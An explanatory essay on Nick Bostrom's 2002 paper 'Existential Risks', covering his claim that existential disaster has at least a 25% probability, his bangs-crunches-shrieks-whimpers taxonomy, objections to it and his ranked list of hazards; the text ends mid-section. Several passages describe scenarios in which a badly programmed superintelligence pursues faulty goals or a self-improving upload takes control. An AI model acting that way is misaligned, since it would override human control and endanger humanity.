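# Nick Bostrom's 2002 judgment that existential disaster has at least a 25% probability

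## The 2002 paper and what its sentence about 25% says

An existential risk is a threat that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual definition. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) surveys how such a disaster might happen, from nuclear war to badly designed machine intelligence. In Bostrom's opinion, it would be misguided to put the probability of one below 25%.

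Bostrom was in his late twenties at the time and not yet well known. His *CV* lists a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics in 2000, followed by two years as a lecturer at Yale. Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Bostrom had earlier studied mathematics, logic, artificial intelligence, physics, computational neuroscience and philosophy. He was also a transhumanist, part of a loose movement of people who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans far beyond their present limits, and he had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. He later worked at Oxford, where he set up the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 to study questions of this kind.

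The paper began as a talk at a gathering in Palo Alto on 20–22 April 2001. The Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation devoted to nanotechnology (the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules), held the gathering for its supporters. The Future of Humanity Institute's listing of the event, *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), gives the talk's title as "Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches: How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". The gathering was less sober than an academic conference. In *Senior Associates at Work and/or Play*, its invitation to the following year's meeting, the Foresight Institute promised a "Nanoschmoozathon" for 200 people who expected huge technological revolutions within five to thirty years.

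On 12 May 2001, three weeks after the talk, Bostrom (2001) announced in a mailing-list message headed *Existential Risks* that he had a "presentable version" in writing. He planned to give the paper again that June at a transhumanist conference in Berlin. The conference announcement, Prengel's *Transvision 2001, June 22-24, Berlin* (2001), listed the talk as "On Extinction Probability of Humanity". The abstract printed below that title does not include the 25% figure or any other probability, and neither does the abstract Bostrom sent round in May or the one he finally published.

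The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* then published the paper in volume 9. The Oxford archive's record dates it 1 March 2002 and lists it as peer reviewed. In one footnote, Bostrom notes that the passage above it was written before the attacks of 11 September 2001, so he was still revising the paper after them. The gap between drafting and publication is why the paper and its 25% figure are sometimes dated 2001 and sometimes 2002. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce had founded the journal in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and the World Transhumanist Association still published it, according to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*. It welcomed subjects that mainstream journals avoided as too speculative. None of this counts against the paper's arguments, but its first readers were already inclined to take drastic technological futures seriously.

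People had worried about the end of humanity long before Bostrom's paper. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) trace the idea of extinction by natural causes back through the nuclear scientists of the 1950s to Byron and Mary Shelley. They date the organised study of existential risk only to the early 2000s and describe its first phase as explicitly transhumanist in outlook. Bostrom's contribution was to group extinction with other outcomes he thought comparably final, and to name and define the class.

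### Scope, intensity and probability

Bostrom derives the definition from a grid that sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people are in danger, and by intensity, meaning how badly each of them would be affected. Three levels of scope and two of intensity make six cells, and he fills five of them with familiar examples.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
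| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |

The X marks existential risk. Bostrom calls a risk global if it affects all of humankind and its successors. He uses "terminal" to cover more than death. For one person, a life sentence in prison or permanent severe brain damage counts as terminal, because the victim survives but loses most of the life he or she hoped to lead. The permanent enslavement of a people is terminal in the same way.

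Applying that idea to the global row gives the definition of an existential risk, which is a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential disaster is the event that occurs when such a risk comes true.

Bostrom counts a disaster as existential only if the damage would be permanent and would affect the species as a whole. He leaves out a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, reasoning that humanity could eventually recover from either. He also leaves out a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which would be a terminal risk for the cities under attack but would not permanently thwart humankind. He calls such events "endurable", but adds that this does not mean acceptable.

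Scope and intensity describe how bad an outcome would be, but not how likely it is. A large asteroid strike and an all-out nuclear war could both belong in the cell marked X but differ enormously in probability, and so not deserve equal worry. Bostrom therefore adds probability as a third dimension. Other things being equal, he says, a risk is more serious if its probability is substantial and if our actions could significantly raise or lower that probability. Much of the paper's practical advice depends on the second condition.

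Bostrom uses "probability" to mean "the best current subjective estimate", a degree of belief based on the available evidence. He could hardly have used a rate calculated from past cases, as an insurer does for car theft, because there is no record of past existential disasters, and he notes that most of the serious risks have no precedent at all. A reader who accepts the grid therefore needs a subjective estimate for the cell marked X.

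### The sentence itself

Bostrom gives a probability late in the paper, in a passage headed "Weighing up the evidence", after a long list of hazards and several more abstract arguments about humanity's prospects. He first writes that, on the balance of evidence, it "would appear unreasonable not to assign a substantial probability" to existential disaster. He then states his "subjective opinion" that "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided", and adds that "the best estimate may be considerably higher".

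Bostrom claims that the probability of existential disaster should be put at 25% or more, not that it equals 25%. He sets no upper limit, so his claim is consistent with an estimate of 30% or 90%. He does not give his own best estimate, and the word "may" leaves open whether it was close to 25% or far above it. Reporting that Bostrom "estimated a 25% risk" therefore mistakes his minimum for his estimate, and probably makes him sound more optimistic than he was.

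Bostrom's claim is primarily about estimates, and only indirectly about the world. "Misguided" is a criticism of anyone who looks at the evidence of 2002 and gives a lower number. A few pages later, Bostrom allows that there is a "fairly broad range of differing estimates that responsible thinkers could make". He may have thought that this whole range lay at or above 25%, or he may have regarded some people with lower estimates as responsible but wrong, and was giving his own view. The phrase "subjective opinion" favours the second, milder reading, though the text leaves both readings possible.

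The short paraphrase "not less than 25%" keeps the lower bound but omits Bostrom's acknowledgment that it is a matter of opinion. It makes a remark about reasonable belief sound like a finding.

Bostrom's sentence gives no deadline. The words "this century" came only in later restatements of the figure. The next paragraph of the paper says that the greatest risks over "a couple of centuries or less" are the ones that advanced civilisation creates for itself. A reader could easily attach that phrase to the 25%, but Bostrom uses it only to rank risks and does not say how much of the 25% falls inside that period.

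The omission of a time frame matters a good deal, because Bostrom's sentence is consistent with very different yearly risks. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk were the same every year. If *r* is the yearly risk and *n* the number of years, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. For that to come to 25% over a single century, the yearly risk must be about 0.29%, or 1 in 350. Over a thousand years it need only be about 1 in 3,500, and over ten thousand years about 1 in 35,000. The first of these risks would be an emergency for people now alive, while the last would give any single century about a 99.7% chance of passing without disaster.

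Bostrom's probability has no deadline, but it does not become a meaningless 100% just because nothing lasts for ever. His definitions do not count it as a disaster if civilisation flourishes for an astronomically long time and then runs out of usable energy, since humanity would by then have realised a good part of its potential. He also introduces the discussion of probability as a way of estimating "our chances of creating a posthuman world", meaning a society of people, or their successors, whom technology has enhanced far beyond present human capacities. Whether we create such a world could one day have a definite answer, even though nobody can say when.

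Much of the paper suggests that Bostrom nevertheless had the near future in mind. Its abstract opens with the suggestion that humankind "may be rapidly approaching a critical phase", and he describes nuclear war and asteroid strikes as preludes to the existential risks of the 21st century. It is a fair guess that he thought most of the danger lay within the next century or two, but no one can calculate a risk per century from his sentence about 25%.

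Finally, the 25% covers existential disasters of every kind, so it sets no minimum on the risk of extinction alone. Bostrom's wording is a little unfortunate here, because he assigns the probability to the hypothesis that such a disaster "will do us in", which sounds like death but by his own definition need not be. Extinction is one of his four categories, and in the others people, or something descended from us, survive with most of their prospects gone. A reader who gave extinction a probability of 10% and all the other permanent failures together 15% would meet Bostrom's minimum exactly, while thinking it quite unlikely that humanity will die out.

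### How much depends on 25%

Right after giving 25% as his minimum, Bostrom writes that even if the probability were much smaller, "say, ~1%", the subject "would still merit very serious attention" because so much is at stake.

The reasoning relies on expected loss, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. About six billion people were alive in 2002, so a 1% chance of losing all of them is an expected loss of 60 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. This figure excludes future generations, whose welfare, Bostrom points out, multiplies the harm by a further factor that depends on how much one discounts future benefits. Even if a critic argued him down from 25% to 1%, the expected loss would still be enormous.

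This makes the case depend more on the stakes than on the probability, so doubts about whether the right figure is 25%, 10% or 3% do little to weaken the demand for serious attention. An opponent would do better to argue that the probability is far below 1%, that the loss of future generations should count for less, or that nothing useful can be done. Bostrom does not say how low the probability could go before the subject stopped deserving attention, so his fallback does not work against someone who puts it at one in a million, unless the stakes are allowed to grow without limit to compensate.

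He builds a rule of thumb on the same foundation, which he calls maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He offers it as a guide to priorities for people who act out of concern for humankind as a whole, and he grants that there are other moral aims. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since some existential risk will remain whatever anyone does, the worst case of every action is existential disaster, so under maximin we should simply make the most of the time left.

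Applying the rule doesn't require an estimate of the total risk, only a judgment about which of two courses of action leaves the smaller chance of disaster. Lowering the risk from 25% to 24% is as good by this measure as lowering it from 2% to 1%, because each adds one percentage point to the chance of an okay outcome.

The total probability could be decisive for someone dividing money between existential risk and, for instance, the relief of present poverty. If the whole risk is 1%, all the effort in the world can reduce it by at most one percentage point, whereas a 25% risk could be reduced by up to twenty-five. Bostrom wants the reduction of existential risk to be a "dominant consideration", which demands much more than serious attention, and a high probability helps him argue for this. Yet even there he rests the argument on the size of the loss, and says he does so because responsible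 people will disagree about the odds.

Bostrom's particular recommendations depend even less on the 25%. He calls for more research because there was almost none, complaining that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risk. He wants extra money for mapping asteroids, a danger he rates as very small, because the work is cheap. His most drastic proposal is that states should be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a country that insists on developing a technology capable of destroying everyone. He would allow this only if failure to act would, in that specific situation, lead to catastrophe "with high probability". A government deciding whether to use force would therefore have to judge the particular danger, and the overall figure, whether 25% or 1%, would not help.

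## What Bostrom counted as existential disaster: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds, according to how far humanity gets before it fails. His milestone was posthumanity, a world of technologically enhanced beings that humans might one day create.

- A bang is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or by a deliberate act.
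- In a crunch, human life goes on in some form, but humankind permanently loses the chance to become posthuman.
- In a shriek, some kind of posthumanity comes about, but it is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable".
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses what we value, until little or nothing of it is left.

The names come from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends "Not with a bang but a whimper", and from the title of the philosopher John Earman's 1995 book on general relativity, *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers, and Shrieks*.

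Bostrom's ranked list of bangs, from weaponised nanotechnology to runaway global warming, mainly presents evidence about particular hazards. But his definition also includes a value judgement, because he assumes that being alive is no worse than not existing. If not existing were better, he writes, humanity's collective suicide would not count as an existential disaster. The other three categories depend much more on a view about which futures are worth having.

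### Crunches

A crunch could begin with a disaster that people survive. After an all-out nuclear war, for instance, survivors might have to rebuild without easily accessible coal, oil and minerals, because earlier generations had used them up. If their descendants never regained present levels of technology, that would be a crunch. Bostrom adds that good records of our technology could make recovery easier.

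A society could also halt its own progress. Bostrom imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to rule the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to guard against revolt. He compares this to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Stagnation might not require a world government, since many regions have struggled to build institutions that support growth, and in many places progress has stopped or reversed for long periods.

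In the case he calls "technological arrest", humans, through no fault of their own, never reach posthumanity because the step proves too difficult. Bostrom also lists "dysgenic" pressures, the old fear that a population will become less intelligent if its cleverest members have the fewest children. He gives this little weight because IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century and he thinks natural selection is far too slow to matter before other developments overtake it.

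Bostrom judges the probability of a crunch to be "much smaller than that of a bang", though he would reconsider if technological and economic development slowed substantially. He gave no general argument for this judgment in 2002, but *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) gives part of one. It argues that the range between bare survival and the highest attainable technology is narrow, and that the longer the period considered, the more likely a civilisation is to leave that range, either by advancing or by collapsing permanently. He adds that anyone who predicts permanent collapse must explain why the survivors would never recover.

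### Shrieks

Bostrom admits that the shriek category is harder to apply because recognising a shriek requires knowing what is desirable. He offers three scenarios that he expects to count as shrieks on most reasonable views.

The most detailed scenario concerns an upload, a human mind transferred from a brain to a computer. An upload would be easier to enhance than a brain because it could run faster or on more hardware. Past a certain point it might become clever enough to improve itself, and each improved version would be better at designing the next. If this happened suddenly, one upload could reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else remained at a roughly human level. It could then prevent anyone else from uploading, and the posthuman world would reflect the wishes of a single egoist. In the worst case, Bostrom says, such a world would be "worse than worthless".

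In his second scenario, a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) takes over and pursues the faulty goals its makers gave it. The third is an intolerant world government, perhaps founded on mistaken religious or ethical convictions. A small group could form such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. Unlike the world government in a crunch, this one allows technology to advance, but it realises only a tiny part of the good that technology makes possible.

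Bostrom thinks that these scenarios have "substantial probability". He does not say whether shrieks are more or less likely than bangs.

Whether an outcome counts as a shriek depends heavily on what "desirable" means. Many people strongly want to stay alive, and Bostrom considers the view that a good posthuman world should include as many of those now alive as possible. On that view, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a shriek, because almost everyone alive today would have died first. Only a breakthrough in extending life, or the widespread use of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), would prevent this. In a footnote, he adds that the world's 150,000 deaths a day would then be part of a disaster already under way.

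Anyone who took this view and expected no such breakthrough would have to put the probability of existential disaster close to 100%, and would find a minimum of 25% far too low. Bostrom says he isn't trying to resolve the question, but his figure makes sense only if he had set this view aside. By 2013 he had moved a long way in the other direction, describing a delay of even several million years as "brief" because he thought it mattered most how well humanity uses the resources of the cosmos over billions of years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the interests of people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that from their standpoint even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

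### Whimpers

Bostrom's main example of a whimper is evolution that selects for the wrong traits. Human evolution is slow because a human generation takes at least about fifteen years. Uploads and machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly and redesign themselves before competitors overtook them, so evolution in a posthuman world might be very fast.

Suppose that some of these beings spend part of their resources on what Bostrom calls "hobbies", activities that we value but that bring no competitive advantage. Beings that spend everything on productive work will grow faster. If property rights were nearly perfect, the hobbyists would keep what they owned, and only their share of the total would shrink. Without such rights, they could die out. Play presumably evolved in humans because it was useful, but nothing guarantees that we would value the most useful activities of the future,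 or even that the beings doing them will be conscious.

Society could protect the hobbyists, for example by taxing everyone else. But a society that refused to support its hobbyists would eventually outcompete those that did. Bostrom therefore suggests that the only escape may be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. But he also lists a world government or superintelligence with the wrong aims among the possible causes of a shriek. He presents the argument as a suggestive story rather than a proof.

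Bostrom mentions a related danger that the economist Robin Hanson had described, a race to colonise space won by those who spend all their resources on sending out more colonists. The other whimper on his list is conquest by a hostile alien civilisation with better technology. He counts it as a whimper because by then humanity might have spread so far through space that conquering it would take a very long time.

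Bostrom writes that both whimpers "appear to have significant probability". He thinks the erosion of our values should be "a weighty concern" in long-term strategy, because choices made soon might start a process that nobody could later stop. But he would leave the threat from aliens to future generations, since we can do nothing about it now. "Weighty concern" is a judgement about priorities, so it doesn't indicate how much whimpers add to the 25%.

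### How the breadth of the definition raises the total

Each category that Bostrom adds to extinction can raise the total probability of existential disaster but can't lower it, because the probability that at least one of several outcomes will happen is at least as high as the probability of any one of them. If the outcomes are mutually exclusive, the total is the sum of their probabilities.

Nobody knows how he would have divided the 25%. Here are two invented divisions, both consistent with his remarks about crunches and shrieks.

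| Category | Invented split A | Invented split B |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | 16% | 6% |
| Crunch | 1% | 1% |
| Shriek | 6% | 12% |
| Whimper | 2% | 6% |
| Total | 25% | 25% |

Someone who believed split A would see sudden extinction as the main danger, while someone who believed split B would expect humanity to survive but worry that it might waste its future. A critic who puts the probability of extinction at 10% thinks it less likely than the first person does and more likely than the second does, yet both splits add up to exactly Bostrom's 25% minimum. Comparing the critic's 10% with Bostrom's 25% therefore doesn't show whether the two disagree.

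The row for bangs is not quite an estimate of the extinction of *Homo sapiens* either, because Bostrom's definition concerns Earth-originating intelligent life. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, used two imaginary cases to show why the difference matters. In one, humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species. *Homo sapiens* has disappeared, but nobody would call that a disaster. In the other, a population of uploads copied from one religious extremist kills every human being, then colonises the cosmos and prospers. Intelligent life has survived and, on a purely technological view of its potential, has done very well.

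The same difficulty affects Bostrom's own list. His bangs include a superintelligence that annihilates humankind, but that machine would presumably be intelligent life that originated on Earth. A person's estimate for the end of our species could therefore be lower or higher than their estimate for existential disaster.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) complain that the media repeatedly misreport the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential disaster as an estimate of extinction.

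Bostrom's definition also counts a failure to develop a technological civilisation as an existential disaster, namely a crunch. So although most of the gravest dangers in his survey come from technology, he concludes that without it "our chances of avoiding existential risks would therefore be nil".

This follows from the definition alone. It would be true even if people without advanced technology lived happily for a billion years, and no discovery about asteroids or viruses could count against it. Oddly, a sceptic who thinks that uploads and superintelligence are fantasies, and who expects human life to continue much as it is now, would have to agree with Bostrom that existential disaster is very likely. The sceptic could object that humanity cannot lose a potential it never had. That objection is compatible with Bostrom's general definition, which refers only to curtailed potential, but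 not with his list of crunches, which includes the case in which the transition to posthumanity is too hard.

### The classification of 2013

In the 2013 paper Bostrom replaced all four categories. He also changed the milestone from posthumanity to "technological maturity", the stage at which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level.

| 2002 | 2013 | Main difference |
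|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | It need not be sudden, but it must come before technological maturity |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Bostrom distinguishes unrecovered collapse, a plateau, and repeated collapse |
| Shriek | Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way |
| Whimper through evolution | Usually flawed realization | The decline is built in when humanity reaches maturity |
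| Whimper through alien conquest | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and loses them later |

Bostrom now splits the whimpers between two classes, flawed realization and subsequent ruination, according to whether a civilisation was already doomed when it reached maturity. If it was, he calls the outcome "ephemeral realization", a form of flawed realization in which a good beginning is bound to decay. The other form is "unconsummated realization", in which humanity never puts its mature technology to good use. His example is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody enjoys the wealth. Subsequent ruination covers civilisations that start well and later meet with disaster. He thinks we can ignore it in practice, because we can influence what happens so late only by giving our successors a good start.

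The new milestone, technological maturity, removes the sceptic's difficulty because it requires only what is feasible. If uploading is impossible, a civilisation can be mature without it. Bostrom also now counts every premature extinction as an existential disaster, even if some theories of value would find it fairly harmless, whereas in 2002 he made an exception for a humanity that was right to end itself. He can therefore call extinction and stagnation purely descriptive categories and say that only the other two require value judgements. But the definition is about as broad as before, and a probability based on it is just as hard to compare with an extinction estimate.

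### Objections to the definition

Disasters other than extinction should count too. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the examples of a war or pandemic that leaves the survivors permanently at subsistence level, and of an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the whole world. If extinction is terrible because it would prevent a vast number of good lives, these outcomes are terrible for much the same reason.

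The word "potential" is a problem because people can disagree about what would fulfil humanity's potential, and no fact will settle the disagreement. Torres observes that a transhumanist may think humanity fulfils its potential by becoming posthuman, while an anarcho-primitivist may think it does so by going back to hunting and gathering.

Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that Bostrom in effect sided with the transhumanists. They point out that his definition puts extinction in a nuclear war in the same class as a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Their criticism came from inside the field. When they first released the paper, Cremer belonged to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp to a similar centre at Cambridge.

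Cremer and Kemp believe that few people share the values behind the definition. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some of those will have been utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view may still be correct. Most people would plausibly reject Bostrom's verdict on the peaceful billion years, but this is a guess, because the figures cover philosophers and transhumanists, not the general public.

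Another objection is that the definition gives mass suffering too little weight. In the 2002 paper Bostrom wrote that even the worst catastrophes in history, including both world wars, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. He called them tragic for the people they struck, but said they had not significantly changed the total of human suffering or happiness, or determined the long-term fate of the species. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody knows whether a single catastrophe can change humanity's course. Bostrom's claim about the world wars is also awkward because his own paper identifies the first atomic explosion as the first man-made existential risk, and the atomic bomb was a product of the Second World War.

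Beard and Torres go further and suggest that Bostrom would have to approve of a stable, advanced civilisation in which suffering greatly exceeded well-being. This seems unfair to the 2002 paper, in which a posthuman world can count as a shriek because it is undesirable. But the four categories do not separate a future full of misery from one that is merely empty or disappointing. In a footnote to the 2013 paper, Bostrom mentions that one could extend his scale to "hellish" outcomes worse than death, but he doesn't explore the idea.

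Suffering that ended would not count, however great, if humanity's prospects recovered. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all their lives and then dies, after which everything returns to normal. She thinks it may be sensible to leave this case out, since it resembles none of the dangers people worry about.

The definition also needs a threshold, because Bostrom counts only drastic losses. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* and elsewhere, he treats avoiding them as the priority, but *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a case where this leads to the wrong choice. A strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make the future 5% less valuable for ever. The government is a good idea if judged only by the probability of existential disaster,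 but it lowers the expected value of the future overall. The same paper quotes Bostrom acknowledging that his concept is most useful if the likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between.

If possible futures vary continuously in value, the probability of a shriek, and therefore the 25% figure, depends heavily on where one draws the line. The probability of a shriek might be small if only futures with less than 1% of the attainable value count, and very large if everything below half does. Bostrom's phrase "extremely narrow" suggests a strict test, but he names no threshold.

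Bostrom had answered some of these objections in advance. In the 2013 paper, he concedes that existential risk is partly an evaluative concept and compares it to "democracy". A jar of pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but some real governments are impossible to classify without a value judgement. Similarly, he argues, almost everyone would agree that something had gone badly wrong if a small population lived miserably in a ruined ecosystem while great technological powers went unused. He also gives reasons for avoiding existential disaster that do not depend on utilitarianism, including the philosopher Robert Adams's idea that we owe some loyalty to the human future as a shared project. Cremer and Kemp accept that these are reasons to avoid extinction, but doubt that they support the rest of the programme.

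Bostrom's main reply is that disagreement about values is a reason for caution. We may be badly confused about what a good future would be, and may not yet be able to imagine the best ones. He argues that we should therefore preserve, and if possible improve, our ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it. Extinction would destroy that ability, and so would a tyranny nobody could ever overthrow.

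The reply is persuasive for those two cases, but less so for a contented society that could develop further and decides not to in each generation. Such a society keeps its options open, but if it never reaches technological maturity, Bostrom's definition still classes it as permanently stagnant. He also lists far greater technological power among the things humanity should acquire to choose well, so a critic who distrusts that power will not regard his advice as neutral.

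Uncertainty about values tends to increase the total as well. Bostrom proposes that if we are unsure whether an outcome would be bad, but sure that it would not be good, we should treat it as bad when we make decisions. He would therefore count some futures that might be terrible as existential risks, even if there is in fact nothing wrong with them. The more of these futures a reader includes, the higher the probability of disaster. Cremer and Kemp would prefer to study the chances of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which societies are worth having, whereas Bostrom's 25% combines the two.

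## The direct evidence: a ranked list of hazards without numbers

Bostrom describes two ways of estimating humanity's chances. The direct way is to list the things that could go wrong, judge how likely each one is, and work out what chance of success remains. The indirect way is to reason from general features of our situation, such as the lack of any sign of alien civilisations, without forecasting particular technologies. Much of his paper lists hazards and reads like preparation for the direct method, but he never uses the list to calculate the chance of success.

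### Adding up the ways to fail

The calculation that Bostrom describes is short. Give each way of failing a probability, add the probabilities together, and subtract the total from one:

chance of success = 1 − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)

Adding the hazards' probabilities is correct only if each one is the chance that this hazard is the one that causes extinction. Humanity can go extinct only once, so these outcomes are mutually exclusive and their probabilities cannot total more than 100%. The figure for nuclear war must therefore exclude futures in which something else destroys us first.

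If each of five hazards has a 5% chance of being the one that causes existential disaster, the total risk is 25%. If instead each has a 5% chance of causing disaster considered on its own, and the five are independent, the chance of escaping them all is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the total risk is 22.6%. Each independent hazard would need a probability of about 5.6% for the total to reach 25%. The two methods give similar totals here, but the gap grows as the probabilities rise. Adding five risks of 30% gives an impossible 150%, whereas treating them as independent gives 83%.

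Real hazards are unlikely to be independent. Hostility between great powers could make several of them more likely at once. If the five disasters were so closely linked that either all or none would happen, the total risk would be only 5%. One technology can also change the danger from another. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could help build defences against nanotechnology, while developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

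Some disasters might be fatal only in combination. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) gives the example of a world so damaged by nuclear war that it lacks the resources to divert an asteroid. Anyone using the direct method would have to include that sequence and count it only once.

Bostrom names some of the things one would need to know. How much harder is it to build a worldwide defence against self-replicating machines than to build the machines? How long could governments keep the technology under strict control? Would superintelligence come first? He says we can guess the answers and base an estimate on them, but he doesn't publish his guesses.

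### The eleven bangs

Bostrom's longest list is of bangs, his term for sudden extinction.

| Order in 2002 | Hazard | Bostrom's main reason or remark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Attack looks easier than defence |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | We can't be sure that anyone would survive |
| 3 | Shutdown of a simulation we live in | Someone could switch it off at any time |
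| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Its makers might give it the wrong goals |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | A virus could combine long latency with high mortality |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | Good engineering could prevent it, but military use might not be so careful |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | New discoveries may bring new ways to destroy the world |
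| 8 | Physics disasters | Experiments sometimes produce surprises |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | Travel, trade and cities help infections to spread |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | The risk is real but very small |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Warming might reinforce itself, as it may have done on Venus |

Bostrom says he tried to put these hazards roughly in order of probability, by his own estimate. He offers the order as "a basis for further discussion", not as a set of firm assertions.

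None of the eleven hazards has a probability attached. The closest thing to one is a frequency for large asteroid impacts, most of which would not kill everybody.

We can infer very little about the total from a ranking without numbers. Suppose the bangs together have a probability of 20%. The first entry must then have at least the average share, about 1.8%, but could account for nearly all of the 20%. The second can have at most 10%, and the last at most 1.8%. The same ranking would fit a total of 2% or 80% equally well, so nobody can reconstruct the 25% from the list.

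Bostrom also lists five crunches, four shrieks and three whimpers, for 23 entries in all. They would need to average about 1.1% each to reach 25%. The number of entries depends partly on how he divided the hazards, so the small average shouldn't make his minimum easier to accept. For example, he lists deliberate and accidental misuse of nanotechnology separately, and merging them would remove an entry without changing the total danger.

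### The order in 2006

Bostrom gave a different order in a talk at the 2006 Singularity Summit (*Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*, Bostrom, 2007). Nanotechnological weapons were still first, but badly programmed superintelligence had moved up to second, and simulation shutdown was third. Nuclear war came after all three.

Bostrom told the audience that his criterion for listing risks was "to some extent arbitrary". He meant the list to contain likely causes of an existential disaster, if one ever happened, and said they were not necessarily the greatest risks at that moment. Nanotechnological weapons, for example, could not kill anyone in 2006 because they did not exist.

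He also said that nuclear holocausts were "probably not going to happen with the arsenals we have today". He probably meant that the existing weapons were too few to cause an existential disaster, because he went straight on to say that future arms races might produce much larger arsenals than those of the Cold War. But the wording is loose, and he could also have been predicting that there would be no war.

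Bostrom gave no new evidence for moving superintelligence up. He may have changed his mind or adjusted the ranking for his audience. The 2002 paper began as a talk to supporters of nanotechnology, while the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence hosted the 2006 talk. The 2006 list also included supervolcanoes and radiation from space, which he had left off the earlier list as too unlikely.

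### Nanotechnology

Bostrom feared self-replicating machines the size of bacteria that would feed on dirt or other organic matter. Anyone who released them could destroy the living world, because the machines could eat it, poison it, burn it or block out the sunlight. He expected a dangerous period between the first such machines and the first reliable defence. The technology might also be hard to police, since unlike nuclear weapons it would need no rare isotopes or large factories. Even if defences could stop a terrorist, rival states might build up arsenals and each see an advantage in striking first.

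He thought an accident (the "gray goo" scenario) was less likely because engineers could guard against it. For instance, they could make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them from working.

Nobody has built anything like this. Some of the most relevant work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, nanotechnologists whom Bostrom cited in 2002. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues built small carbon structures by moving molecules into position mechanically (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). They pressed a silicon surface against an upright molecule with two carbon atoms at its tip, then drew it back, leaving the carbon pair bonded to the silicon. Nine pairs formed an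 X of 18 atoms. The basic transfer worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%.

The same company can also remove atoms. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) redesigned the molecule to pull silicon atoms out of the surface, and it did so in all 163 recorded attempts. They removed about ten atoms in sequence to make a pattern.

These results support the old claim that people can build things by putting atoms where they want them, but they are still extremely far from a self-copying robot. A bacterium contains roughly a hundred billion atoms. At a success rate of 93% per step, a hundred steps in a row would go right only about once in a thousand tries, though Blue and colleagues can already correct some errors. The experiments also took place in a very hard vacuum, most of them at about −269 °C, while Bostrom's machines would have to work in soil.

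ÓhÉigeartaigh's review mentions atomically precise manufacturing only in passing, as a technology that is still theoretical. First place now looks much too high for it on any list of hazards for the next few decades. The ranking is less clearly wrong for Bostrom's purpose, because his 25% has no deadline and slow progress delays the danger without removing it. Superintelligence might also speed up the technology's development, as Bostrom pointed out, but then it would be hard to say which of the two hazards the probability should be assigned to.

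### Nuclear war

Bostrom's case for putting nuclear war second is rather cautious. He argues that an all-out war counts as a risk because we can't be sure it wouldn't exterminate humankind. He adds that scientists did not understand the climatic effects well, that future arsenals could be larger, and that civilisation might collapse even if some people survived. The first point justifies including nuclear war on the list, but it can hardly justify second place, since we can't be sure about most of the other entries either.

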